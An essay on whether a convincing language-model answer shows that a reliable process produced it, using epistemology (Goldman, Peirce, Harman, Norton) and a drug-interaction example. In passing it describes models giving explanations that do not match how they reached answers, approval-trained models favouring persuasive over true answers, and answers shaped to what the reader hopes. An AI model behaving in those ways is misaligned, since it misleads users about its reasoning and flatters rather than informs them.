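# Does a persuasive language-model output show that a reliable reasoning process produced it?

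## What a convincing answer is supposed to show

Large language models are computer programs that answer questions in fluent prose. Their users often cannot check an answer, so they judge it by how convincing it reads. Many then infer that the process that produced it must work well. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning, from a fact to the hypothesis that would best explain it, abduction or inference to the best explanation.

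A reader who knows no pharmacology asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together. It gives her a clear page that says yes, explains how the body breaks down each drug and why the two should not interfere, and lists a few references. She finds the page convincing and comes to believe that something competent worked through her question. The page is her only evidence for that belief, which is about the process, meaning whatever happened in the model between the question and the answer. She has not seen that process.

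People reason like this all the time, and it often serves them well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of a walker who sees what looks like a picture of Winston Churchill in the sand. An ant could have traced it while crawling about, as in the opening pages of Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth, and History* (1981). But the walker concludes that somebody drew it because that is a much simpler explanation of the likeness, though he could still be wrong.

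The man who finds the portrait on the beach has two advantages over the reader with the medicines. First, he knows enough about ants and people to judge that a person is more likely to have drawn it. She knows almost nothing about how a language model works, or how often one produces a page like hers when the answer should have been no. Second, he concludes only that somebody drew this face, not that the same person could draw another on request. She needs to conclude that the process behind her answer usually gets questions like hers right.

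### How a language model produces an answer

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Training on an enormous body of text adjusts a network until it gives the probability of each possible next token after any stretch of text. To answer a question, the program uses these probabilities to pick a token, usually with some randomness, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. If search is switched on, the product adds the pages it finds to the text that the model continues.

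A language model generates text one word at a time from probabilities, but that description leaves open how the network arrives at the probabilities. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes tracing some of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, candidate rhyme words were already active inside it before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. So a model can produce text word by word and still compute well ahead of the next word. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

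Developers usually add a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of outputs and adjust the model towards outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. What this improves depends on what the raters could check. Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that a reward based on approval trains the model to win approval, and that it carries information about the truth only to the extent that the raters relied on something sensitive to the truth, such as records or test results.

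Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the final answer. The model generates the trace token by token, just as it does the answer, and the answer continues from the trace, so the trace can influence it. According to Anthropic, extended traces often lead to better answers. That doesn't show that a trace reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers call the degree to which it does "faithfulness".

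### Four claims in one

A reader who calls a model's answer good may mean any of four things. The first is that the answer persuades her to accept its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. The second is that the conclusion is correct. The third is that the process that produced the answer is reliable, meaning that it gives mostly correct answers across a stated range of questions. The fourth is that the reasons in the answer are the ones that led the model to its conclusion. She can observe only the first directly. Any of the first three can be true while the next one is false.

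Well-made text with a wrong conclusion is easy to find. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which 38 models worked through graduate economics problems with and without a misleading passage added. The passage cut the share of correct answers from 0.622 to 0.491 and left the form of the explanations intact. Good form is only a stand-in for persuasion, but it's most of what a reader outside the subject can judge. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave models mechanics problems that two independent solvers had shown to be physically impossible, without warning them. Across three recent models, 12 of 90 replies failed to reject the problem, and an engineer reading one of them would have had an answer to an impossible problem.

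An unreliable process can also reach a correct conclusion. A chatbot that answered yes whenever it was asked if two medicines were safe together would be right about every pair that is safe, and everything it wrote about those pairs could be true. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, imagines a man named Nelson who reaches a very complex mathematical truth by utterly confused reasoning. Something similar may occur in base models, which have had only next-token training. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) considers the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," and argues that a base model would continue with "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow, through the same circuits that produce valid conclusions from other premises. On that argument, the valid conclusions are by-products of generating plausible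 wording. The argument covers only base models and may not apply to chatbots, which have had further training.

A language model can reach a correct answer by one process and describe a different one when asked to explain it. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other fixing its last digit. It correctly answers 95, but when asked how it got there, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic separately. Humans can show a milder version of this gap. Goldman mentions savants who calculate correctly but cannot report how.

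The model's account of carrying the 1 is sound arithmetic, but it doesn't describe how the model got the answer. An explanation can therefore be sound without being faithful, and most counts of "bad reasoning" measure soundness. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models and found that 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model, came with flawed written reasoning. A flawed trace could still be entirely faithful if the model did follow the bad steps and reached the right answer by luck. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in the chatbots most people use.

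### Reliability, and of what

Discussions of reliable processes usually start with Goldman's paper on what makes a belief justified. He noticed that the ways of forming beliefs that people distrust (wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalization) often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. He therefore made justification depend on reliability, defined as "the tendency of a process to produce beliefs that are true rather than false". On this view, called process reliabilism, a reliable process will still sometimes produce a false belief, so the reader's page could be wrong even if she had good reason to trust its source. The process also doesn't have to be human. *Grounds for trust* (2019) applies the definition to computer simulations, whose results researchers may believe when the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time.

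Goldman also saw that only a type of process, which can happen again, has an error rate, and that any single event belongs to many types. He called this a critical problem for his analysis, and Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, developed it into a full objection. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. Her process belongs to the type "forming a belief by sight", but also to "classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves" and "identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction". The last generally goes badly, although the obstruction here is a transparent window. These types succeed at very different rates, so we can't say whether the process was reliable until we pick one. Narrowing the type doesn't help by itself because, as Goldman observed, a type so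 narrow that it occurs only once is either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

The page about the two medicines has the same trouble. It came from "this model", from "this model on drug questions" and from "this model with search switched on", and each of these has its own error rate. The differences can be large:

- The subject matters, even within medicine. In *RxSafeBench* (2025), a test built on simulated consultations, the model DeepSeek-R1 got 59.27% of cases right when the issue was a contraindication (a condition that rules a drug out) and 38.12% when it was an interaction between drugs. Those are scores of an older model, but a single figure for "medication safety" would have hidden the gap then and could hide one now.
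- The wording of the request matters too. When Yang and Wang retested four models, offering "flawed" as a possible verdict and asking for the defect, three of them rejected significantly more of the impossible problems. Three also solved fewer of the valid ones.
- So does the definition of an error. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports how physicians judged 888 replies from four public chatbots. Depending on the chatbot, they found 21.6% to 43.2% of the replies problematic, but only 5% to 13% unsafe.

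Conee and Feldman thought the prospects for a principled way to choose the process type were "worse than bleak". Defenders have kept trying to find one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) surveys their attempts. Beebe's proposal, the easiest to apply to machines, is to use the broadest class of cases that can't be divided further into groups with different success rates. Critics reply that this either fails to single out one class or makes the class so narrow that reliability depends only on whether the one belief is true. Goldman later gave a less demanding answer, that someone who watches a friend make four out of five basketball shots can call her method fairly reliable without being able to describe it.

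The basketball answer works because the watcher has seen many shots of one kind, whereas a reader with one page has seen the equivalent of a single shot. She doesn't need the philosophical problem solved, as long as whoever claims reliability defines the class of cases before counting successes. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) builds this into its definition, which makes reliability depend on a specified failure criterion and scoring process rather than treating it as an intrinsic property of the model. Reynolds makes the related point that reliability assessments apply to the model together with whatever records, tools and checkers are active during the task. Calling a chatbot with search "reliable on medical questions" invites people to assume that its success on questions guidelines can answer extends to questions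 that depend on facts about the patient.

Hers may be one of the latter. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), a study of a psychiatric chatbot, calls most questions about drug interactions highly context-dependent and would leave them to a clinician. The class that matters to her is something like "this version, with these search settings, asked whether two named drugs interact without being told the person's doses or history". She is unlikely to find a published error rate for that class, and a good score for "this model" is a poor substitute.

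### Reliable is not the same as reasoning

Reasoning well and being reliable are different things. A printed table of drug interactions is reliable if its entries are correct, but it does no reasoning. The philosopher David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature, and a thermometer does not reason either. Faultless reasoning can also reach a false conclusion if it starts from false premises. Goldman allowed for this with the notion of conditional reliability, which a process has when enough of its outputs are true given that its inputs are. A chatbot that summarises search results without distortion might be conditionally reliable and still give the reader a wrong answer because the web page it used was wrong.

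A model's explanations can improve without its answers becoming more accurate. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 spotted falsified definitions with its reasoning mode on and off. Accuracy was 96.1% with reasoning and 96.2% without, but reasoning took the written explanations from occasionally mistaken to almost always correct. Someone who read only the explanations would have thought the system had improved, although its verdicts on that task were no more reliable.

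Researchers disagree about whether language models reason at all. Floridi and colleagues hold that models generate text from learned associations and only appear to infer, because the human writing they learned from is full of inferences. Anthropic's results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of that view. Asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated an internal representation of Dallas being in Texas and combined it with another for Austin being the capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with a California one, the output changed to Sacramento. A memorised reply would probably not change this way, but it is unclear whether two linked associations count as reasoning, and one short question is a small sample. The reader with the medicines doesn't need to settle this dispute, because an answer looked up in a complete and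 correct memorised table of interactions would serve her better than excellent reasoning from a wrong fact about one of the drugs.

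## Deduction, induction and abduction applied to one answer

The reader with the two medicines has a single page of text and wants to know whether the process that produced it is reliable. She could try deduction, induction or abduction, the three kinds of inference that logicians usually distinguish. Deduction and induction both require information she doesn't have. Abduction seems to require only the page, which is probably why people use it so readily.

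### Three inferences from the same page

In a deduction, the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a familiar form: all As are Bs, a is an A, so a is a B. Suppose that the argument on the page, without the detail, goes like this:

> Two drugs do not interfere with each other if different enzymes break them down.
>
> Different enzymes break down these two drugs.
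>
> So these two drugs do not interfere with each other.

She can see that the conclusion follows without knowing any pharmacology, but she can't confirm the premises, and the one about drugs in general is false. Two drugs that both slow clotting can cause dangerous bleeding together, whichever enzymes break them down. New facts can't overturn a valid deduction from true premises, but the premises are the part a newcomer to a subject is least able to judge. Deduction is more useful to her when she can verify every step herself, as in a short calculation, or when a computer can check a formal proof. Even then, she would learn only that this answer is right, not how often the model's answers are right.

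Induction projects from observed frequencies. In the encyclopedia's example, 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, Louise is a Flemish college student, and so Louise speaks both. For the medicines, imagine that a pharmacist had checked 200 of the model's earlier answers about pairs of drugs:

> The pharmacist found 190 of the 200 answers correct.
>
> The answer on this page is of the same kind and from the same model.
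>
> So the answer on this page is probably correct.

To reason this way she needs the checked answers, and her question has to be of the kind that the pharmacist checked. The inference doesn't guarantee that her answer is right, or that the next 200 will come out the same. In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the term "abduction", illustrates what it does offer with a handful of coffee beans from a bag. If one in ten is a female berry, he concludes that about a tenth of the whole bag is too, or else that further handfuls will correct the ratio. Correction in the long run is little help to someone about to take two pills. The inference also fails if the sample is skewed. If the pharmacist checked only safe pairs, even the chatbot that always answers yes would have a perfect score.

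Many people rely on a cruder induction, reasoning that because the chatbot has never misled them, as far as they know, it won't mislead them now. In *A Neglected Argument* (1908), Peirce called this kind of reasoning "the weakest of arguments" because a single fact can demolish it, as happened in the late eighteenth century to the scientific opinion that no stones fall from the sky. He contrasted it with gradual induction, in which each new case leads to a new estimate of how much truth there is in the hypothesis. That requires checking how each case turned out, and feeling fine after taking a chatbot's advice is usually weak evidence that the advice was right.

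Abduction, in its modern textbook version, starts from some evidence and a list of candidate explanations, and infers that the best explanation on the list is true:

> The page is clear, well argued and convincing. A reliable process explains this better than anything else she can think of. So a reliable process produced the page.

To do this, she needs a list of explanations that contains the true one (philosophers call a list without it a "bad lot") and enough knowledge to rank the candidates, but no pharmacology or checked answers. Even then, her conclusion could be false. According to the encyclopedia, many people who broadly accept the textbook rule find it too strong and would let her infer only that the best explanation is probably or approximately true. New information can also defeat her conclusion without showing that she was wrong about the page.

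### One more premise

Induction and abduction are ampliative, meaning that the conclusion goes beyond what the premises contain. In the induction, the pharmacist's 200 answers don't include hers. In the abduction, no sentence on the page describes the process that produced her answer. Deduction isn't ampliative, because the premises that drugs broken down by different enzymes don't interfere, and that these two drugs are broken down by different enzymes, already contain the conclusion that these two don't interfere.

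Abduction usually goes further beyond the evidence than induction does. In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), Peirce observed that induction infers from some facts to others like them, whereas hypothesis, his word at the time for abduction, infers a fact of a different kind, often one that nobody could observe directly. He considered induction much the stronger of the two. The pharmacist uses induction to infer from some answers to others, while the reader uses abduction to infer from a piece of writing how a model works.

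Deduction is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more. Induction and abduction reach beyond their premises, which makes them non-monotonic: an extra premise can undermine a conclusion that the original premises supported. In the encyclopedia's example, Tim and Harry had a terrible row that ended their friendship. Someone then sees them jogging together, and the best explanation seems to be that they have made up. But if you then learn that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss, the jogging is no longer much of a reason to think they have made up, although they may have.

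The reader's abduction no longer supports its conclusion once we add the premise that the model writes equally well when it is wrong. She still finds the page as clear as before, but a process that often gets drug questions wrong would also have written a page like this, so a reliable process no longer explains the page any better than an unreliable one. The new premise removes the support that the page seemed to give and leaves her with whatever she had reason to believe before she read it. It doesn't suggest that the answer is wrong or that the model is unreliable.

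The same premise doesn't affect the deduction or the induction, because only the abduction used the quality of the writing as evidence. A sound argument about enzymes would stay sound no matter how well the model writes when it is wrong, and the pharmacist judged the answers only by whether they were correct.

The premise is probably too strong if "equally" is taken strictly, but something close to it held in the economics experiment, where the misleading passages made the answers worse but not the form of the explanations. If models write slightly worse when they are wrong, the abductive inference still has a little support, and how much depends on whether the reader could notice the difference.

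### Peirce's reason to suspect

Peirce first described abduction, which he called hypothesis, as a rearranged deduction, and his 1878 paper illustrates it with bags of beans. The rule is that all the beans from this bag are white, the case is that these beans are from this bag, and the result is that these beans are white. Someone makes a deduction by inferring the result from the rule and the case, an induction by inferring the rule from the case and the result, and a hypothesis by guessing the case from the rule and the result.

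Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, point out that this last pattern is the fallacy that logic textbooks call affirming the consequent. The beans could have come from another bag of white beans. The reader's inference is invalid as a deduction because it has the same form: reliable processes produce convincing pages, this page is convincing, so a reliable process produced it.

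The inference can still be a reasonable guess, and Peirce's story suggests that this depends partly on whether other explanations have been checked. He finds a handful of white beans on a table in a room with several bags, and only "after some searching" finds a bag that holds nothing but white beans, so he has looked into at least some of the bags. The reader of a persuasive answer has only one explanation in mind, reliable reasoning, and hasn't checked any others.

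In the same paper, Peirce warned against supposing that things strongly alike in some respects are therefore more likely to be alike in others. He thought this was the most common mistake in practical logic. His warning is too sweeping, since some features do go together, but it applies well to the reader. Her page resembles a pharmacist's advice in tone, layout and vocabulary, and she assumes that it is also as accurate.

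In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce said that his early papers had kept the three kinds of inference properly apart, but that while writing a later one on probable inference he had been so preoccupied with induction that he "forgot the peculiarities of Abduction". In a lecture at Harvard that year, he gave the version of abduction that philosophers now usually quote. In it, someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

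The word "suspect" matters because, for Peirce, abduction suggests only that something may be so, whereas deduction shows that it must be and induction that it actually is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, the investigator then deduces what else would be true if the hypothesis were, checks these predictions, and uses induction to reach a verdict. Peirce never mentions a best explanation in his writings on abduction.

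Peirce claimed that abduction is the only kind of inference that introduces new ideas, but Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that A appears in the second premise, so whoever uses Peirce's schema must already have thought of A. Frankfurt also considered reading the schema as a filter that picks out hypotheses worth investigating, but rejected this because infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact, and a filter that lets them all through is useless. According to the encyclopedia, however, a hypothesis can imply a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, so perhaps only a handful would pass. Even then, the most the reader could conclude from the schema is that the hypothesis "a reliable process wrote this" is worth checking.

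Peirce's 1878 paper gives three rules for testing a hypothesis. The tester should state the hypothesis as a question before looking at the evidence, avoid picking the kind of prediction for which the hypothesis is already known to work, and record failures as honestly as successes. The reader could ask the same chatbot about other pairs of drugs and check its answers with a pharmacist, as long as she includes some dangerous pairs and counts the errors. Asking the chatbot to explain the same answer again, and finding the second explanation convincing too, would break all three rules.

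### Does a fluent answer still surprise anyone?

Peirce's schema applies only to a surprising fact. The philosopher of science John Norton (2021) complains in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that Peirce defined neither "surprising" nor "a matter of course". *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, relates surprise to what the person already knows. On that account, the same page can surprise one reader and not another.

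Ten years ago, a clear, well-argued page about drug interactions from a computer program would have surprised almost anyone. Chatbots now produce such pages routinely, on all kinds of subjects. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of competent prose, which explains the fluency, so a reader who knows this would expect a fluent page whether or not the model is right about drugs. A reader who has never used a chatbot might still be amazed, but only because of her inexperience, and the amazement would probably wear off by the tenth page.

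Another of Peirce's examples shows what better evidence would look like. The police suspect a man of writing an anonymous note on a torn piece of paper. In a desk that only he could open, they find another piece whose torn edge fits the note exactly. The inference that he wrote it is a good one because two torn pieces are extremely unlikely to fit by accident. The reader likewise needs evidence that an incompetent process would be unlikely to produce. If the model had warned her about a rare interaction that she had never heard of and a pharmacist then confirmed it, she would have real grounds to suspect, in Peirce's sense, that a reliable process produced the answer. Genuine references that support the claims on the page would also count for something, though for less if the model had search switched on. Clear paragraphs are weak evidence because an incompetent process could produce them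 too.

People often make abductions from unsurprising facts. A wet lawn surprises nobody, but it is a good reason to think that it rained, because the lawn would probably be dry otherwise. Salimi and colleagues accept that abduction can start from mundane observations, and the modern textbook rule doesn't include surprise as a condition. Even without that condition, the reader's page is little evidence that the model is reliable, because it would probably look much the same if the model were unreliable.

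### Harman's step from suspicion to belief

The idea that a good explanation can justify believing a hypothesis, and not just testing it, gets its modern name from the philosopher Gilbert Harman's paper *The Inference to the Best Explanation* (1965). The inference goes from the premise that a hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other would to the conclusion that it is true. Several hypotheses can usually explain the same evidence, so Harman required a person to be able to reject all the alternatives before drawing the conclusion. He suggested judging explanations by which is simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and which explains more, but he declined to elaborate on how to make this judgment.

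Harman's conclusion is much stronger than Peirce's and needs more support, but the shared vocabulary makes this easy to miss. McAuliffe complained in 2015 that philosophers had given Peirce's word a new meaning and then used his work to make their own idea look respectable. Aizawa (2025), in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, considers this unfair to Harman, who said only that his inference "corresponds approximately" to abduction. Either way, "abduction" now covers both suspecting something and believing it. A reader can start by suspecting that a competent process wrote her page, which takes almost no evidence, and end up believing it without having ruled out a single alternative.

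The reader may also be unable to rule out alternatives. Aizawa imagines asking a person who has seen footprints on a beach how she knows that they didn't come from the radioactive decay of foot-shaped portions of the sand. She might well reply, "What is radioactive decay?" Aizawa's point is that we shouldn't assume people have weighed every rival explanation, consciously or otherwise, since they may lack the concepts to do it. Failing to consider the rival is harmless in this case because it is absurd. Explanations that depend on how a language model produces text are not absurd, and a reader who has never heard how it does so can't have rejected them.

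Harman's main aim, though, was to show that good inductions are inferences to the best explanation. On his view, we may go from "all observed As are Bs" to "all As are Bs" when the general claim best explains what we observed. The model answered 190 of the pharmacist's 200 questions correctly, and the best explanation may be that it gets about 95 per cent of such questions right. But the pharmacist may have chosen well-known pairs of drugs, or the model's training text may have contained those questions and their answers. If either of these explains the score better, we can no longer infer much from it about the reader's question. So the induction depends on rejecting rival explanations as well as on counting correct answers.

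Harman supported his view with an example about testimony. A man who learns something from a journal article relies on the belief that no misprint has made the sentence false. That belief is naturally part of an inference to the best explanation of how the sentence came to be printed, but it plays no part in an induction from the journal's past accuracy. The reader of the medicines page relies on many similar beliefs, such as that the model didn't invent a reference because it looked right, and she has probably never considered most of them.

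### Norton's objection

Norton doubts that there is a general rule of this kind. He worked through standard examples from the history of science, looking for what makes a good explanation good evidence, and did not find it. In these examples, scientists tended first to show that their theory did better than particular competitors, because the evidence contradicted those competitors or because accepting them required further assumptions for which nobody had evidence. They then tended to assume that no other theory would do better still. Norton calls this assumption the fragile part and notes that scientists often leave it unstated.

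One of Norton's cases is Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna in the 1840s. His hospital had two maternity divisions, and far more women died of childbed fever in one than in the other. Semmelweis realised that only the doctors and students in the deadlier division came to deliveries from autopsies, and when he made them disinfect their hands, the difference in deaths disappeared. The philosopher Peter Lipton had used the story as his main example of inference to the best explanation. Norton replies that Semmelweis just looked for the difference between the divisions that caused the extra deaths, and that the quality of the explanation played no part in the inference. The reader can't look for such a difference, because she has only one page and nothing to compare it with, such as the page the same model would have written about two drugs that are dangerous together.

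Norton also thinks that philosophers have made the inference look easier than it is by choosing examples about human actions. Bootprints in fresh snow have only one credible explanation, whereas scientists usually have to work hard to exclude the alternatives. Nearly all of Harman's examples are of the easy kind, with detectives, witnesses and the butler, and so is the portrait of Churchill in the sand. A page from a chatbot also feels like an easy case because it reads as though a person wrote it.

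According to Norton, an explanatory inference is good because of particular facts about the case. Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* gives the example of wet grass, which is a sign of rain in New England. In Arizona at the height of the dry season, it is more likely to be a sign of sprinklers, especially if the street is dry. The evidence and the rule are the same in both places, but the conclusion changes because the local facts do. Norton holds that induction works in the same way. Aizawa reports that Norton compares the inference from "some men are mortal" to "all men are mortal" with the inference from "some men are Greeks" to "all men are Greeks". The two inferences have the same form, but only the one about mortality is good.

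Harman thinks that explanation is basic and that induction depends on it, while Norton thinks that both depend on facts about the subject. (Other philosophers reverse Harman's claim and treat abduction as a kind of induction.) On both Harman's view and Norton's, the reader needs knowledge that isn't on the page, so their disagreement matters to her mainly for how much she can rely on simplicity. "Something competent worked through my question" is a simple explanation, and for Harman that counts in its favour. For Norton it counts for little until the reader has a fact to support it, such as that this model rarely writes a reassuring page about a dangerous pair.

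Norton's view seems to fit better here. The explanation seems simple to her mainly because it is the right one for pages that people write, and she doesn't know whether it carries over to a language model. A defender of Harman could fairly reply that people often have to choose between explanations before they have such facts. But she doesn't have to choose yet, because she can still draw Peirce's more modest conclusion and check with the pharmacy.

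### Whether the model performs abduction is another question

The reader makes all of these inferences about the model. Researchers also study whether models perform abduction themselves, for example when suggesting a diagnosis from a set of symptoms. Salimi and colleagues divide the task into generating possible explanations and selecting the best one, and report conflicting findings. One earlier survey suggested that abduction is the easiest of the three kinds of reasoning for language models, while another study found that models often do poorly at it despite being good at deduction.

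Abe and colleagues tested this with 216 short problems made from syllogisms. Each problem gave a rule and an observation, then offered a hypothesis, its negation, and the option "Neither is a good explanation", which was correct in half of the problems. GPT-4, without worked examples, solved 42% of them, compared with 72% of the matching deductions, and never chose "neither" when it should have. Llama-3-70B, given eight worked examples, solved 75% overall and 63% of the "neither" problems. These models are several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the error of choosing an explanation when none is good still matters because people make it too. Lipton therefore added a condition to the usual rule, so that we infer the best explanation only if it is good enough.

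Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that higher scores wouldn't prove that a model reasons by explanation, and Floridi and colleagues deny that current models perform abduction at all. Whether or not models perform abduction, one that is excellent at explaining the clues in a detective story could still be unreliable about drug interactions.

The two questions are easy to confuse when the answer is itself an explanation, as hers is. Lipton distinguished "lovely" explanations, which would give us the most understanding if they were true, from "likely" ones, which are probably true. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and argues that training them to produce text that people find compelling favours lovely explanations over likely ones. The story about the enzymes is lovely, but it rests on a false general claim about drugs.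 It could still persuade the reader that the drugs are safe together and that whatever wrote the page must understand pharmacology.

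## Rival explanations of a convincing answer

Suppose the reader considers other explanations of her page before drawing conclusions about the process behind it. She compares only two explanations, that a reliable process produced the page and that the model strung words together at random. Random words wouldn't form clear paragraphs about enzymes, so the reliable process seems far more likely, but only because the alternative is so implausible. If she had also considered a model that writes equally clear pages about safe and dangerous pairs of drugs, the comparison would have been much closer.

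### The best of a bad lot

Under the textbook rule of abduction, a reader accepts the best available explanation as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this draws an absolute conclusion from a premise that only compares the candidate explanations with each other. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that someone who follows the rule may end up believing "the best of a bad lot".

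The rule leads mostly to true conclusions only if the best of all possible explanations is usually true and people have usually thought of it. Van Fraassen attacked the second condition. People hardly ever consider every possible explanation, so they could trust the rule only if they naturally tended to think of the right one, which he found implausible.

The inference has both succeeded and failed in astronomy. In the nineteenth century, Uranus didn't follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Leverrier and John Couch Adams independently suggested that an unknown planet was responsible, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and in 1859 Leverrier again inferred an unknown planet, this time close to the Sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan and looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new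 theory of gravity. Leverrier reasoned in much the same way both times, but the second time he had no way of knowing that the true explanation wasn't among those he had considered.

Unlike Leverrier, who knew a great deal about planets, the reader knows very little about language models. Two habits of thought may also make her short list of explanations look better than it is. According to the encyclopedia, people who can think of an explanation for a possible event tend to overestimate how likely the event is. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people sometimes grossly overrate simple explanations compared with more complicated ones. The explanation "something competent worked through my question" is both easy to think of and simple, so both habits may favor it, though neither finding directly tests the textbook rule.

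### Repairing the rule

One possible repair is to add "none of the above" to the list of candidate explanations. This extra candidate is true if all the others are false, so the longer list must contain a truth. Peter Lipton suggested something like this in 1993. But nobody can judge how well "none of the above" explains anything, because no definite predictions follow from it. For the reader, it would cover both a careful model that relied on an outdated web page and a careless model that reassures everyone, and these would get different questions wrong. It will therefore rank low as an explanation, or not at all, and she will still choose the reliable process, though she can take the extra candidate as a reminder to keep some doubt.

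Another repair is Lipton's condition that the best explanation must also be good enough, which Alan Musgrave had proposed in similar terms. This would stop someone from accepting a poor explanation just because the others are worse, and there is some evidence that people do apply such a condition in at least some contexts. Philosophers have no agreed standard for "good enough", however. The condition also wouldn't help the reader, because a reliable process would explain a clear and well-argued page very well, just as the planet Vulcan would have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit if it had existed. Some unreliable processes would explain the page about equally well, and the condition does nothing to bring these to her attention.

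Theo Kuipers instead weakens the conclusion to match the premise. If one candidate explains the evidence better than the others, he argues, we may infer only that it is closer to the truth than they are. This version avoids van Fraassen's objection because it doesn't assume that anyone has thought of the right explanation, but it needs an account of what "closer to the truth" means. The reader could then conclude that "a reliable process wrote this" is closer to the truth than "the model produced random words". That conclusion is probably correct, but it doesn't help the reader decide whether to take two pills together.

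She can get from Kuipers's conclusion back to the belief she wants only if she is certain that she has missed no explanation as good as her favourite. None of the repairs can give her that certainty. She could get closer to it by finding out what else might have produced the page, which requires knowledge of language models rather than a better rule of inference.

### Explanations that nobody has thought of

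Experts can also choose from a bad lot of explanations. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly accepted theories without thinking of others that their evidence supported equally well and that later scientists came to believe. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. One of his examples is Darwin's theory of heredity, which held that the parts of the body shed tiny particles that gather in the reproductive cells. Darwin assumed that a parent's features must cause the same features in the child. According to Stanford, he didn't consider that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material.

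Van Fraassen objects that people could be missing the true explanation. Stanford adds evidence that good scientists have often missed it, and argues by induction from that record. One reply is that modern science has many more people looking for alternatives, which should make such failures rarer. That may be true of mature sciences, but the study of how language models work is young. Someone who had seen only Claude 3.5 Haiku's correct answer to 36 plus 59 would probably not guess that the model had worked it out along two parallel paths.

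Archaeologists now have to consider that sharp stone flakes at ancient sites may have been made by accident. They had long read such flakes as signs that early humans or their relatives deliberately made cutting tools. In 2016 Tomos Proffitt and colleagues reported that wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil accidentally made similar flakes when they hammered stones against other stones. The researchers didn't see the monkeys use the flakes for cutting. In 2023 Proffitt and colleagues reported that macaques in Thailand also made flakes by accident while cracking nuts with stones.

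Once archaeologists learned that monkeys can make stone flakes by accident, a single ancient flake became weaker evidence of deliberate toolmaking, even if they had reasoned well from what they knew before. The discovery doesn't show that earlier conclusions about particular sites were wrong, because archaeologists often have other evidence, such as cut marks on animal bones or signs that someone turned a stone in a planned way to strike off several flakes. An accidental process is much less likely to leave these. A persuasive language-model output is like a single flake. To conclude that a reliable reasoning process produced it, a reader would need further evidence that an unreliable process would be much less likely to leave.

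### Five processes that could have written the page

The table lists five processes that could have produced a clear page saying the two medicines are safe together. For each one, the last column gives a result that would be evidence for it, but not proof.

| Process | Is it reliable? | Is it reasoning? | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step inference from sound premises | Yes, if the model usually gets the steps right | Yes | The answer changes when she adds a fact that matters, such as kidney disease, and stays the same when she adds one that doesn't |
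| Recall of a correct source | Yes, for pairs that the source covers | No | Answers are good for well-documented pairs and poor for new or obscure ones |
| Fluent continuation with no check | No | No | The model writes an equally confident page about a drug that doesn't exist |
| An answer fixed first and argued for afterwards | As reliable as whatever fixed the answer | The written argument isn't what led to the answer | The answer stays the same when someone refutes the argument |
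| Agreement with what the reader seems to want | No, it is right only when what she wants to hear is true | Not about the drugs | The answer changes with what she seems to hope |

A recalled answer is only as reliable as the texts the model learned from. Floridi and colleagues remark that a model trained solely on astrological texts would give astrologically plausible answers. A model that learned from accurate drug references could be very reliable about the drug pairs they cover, but the reader can't tell from an answer which texts it depends on.

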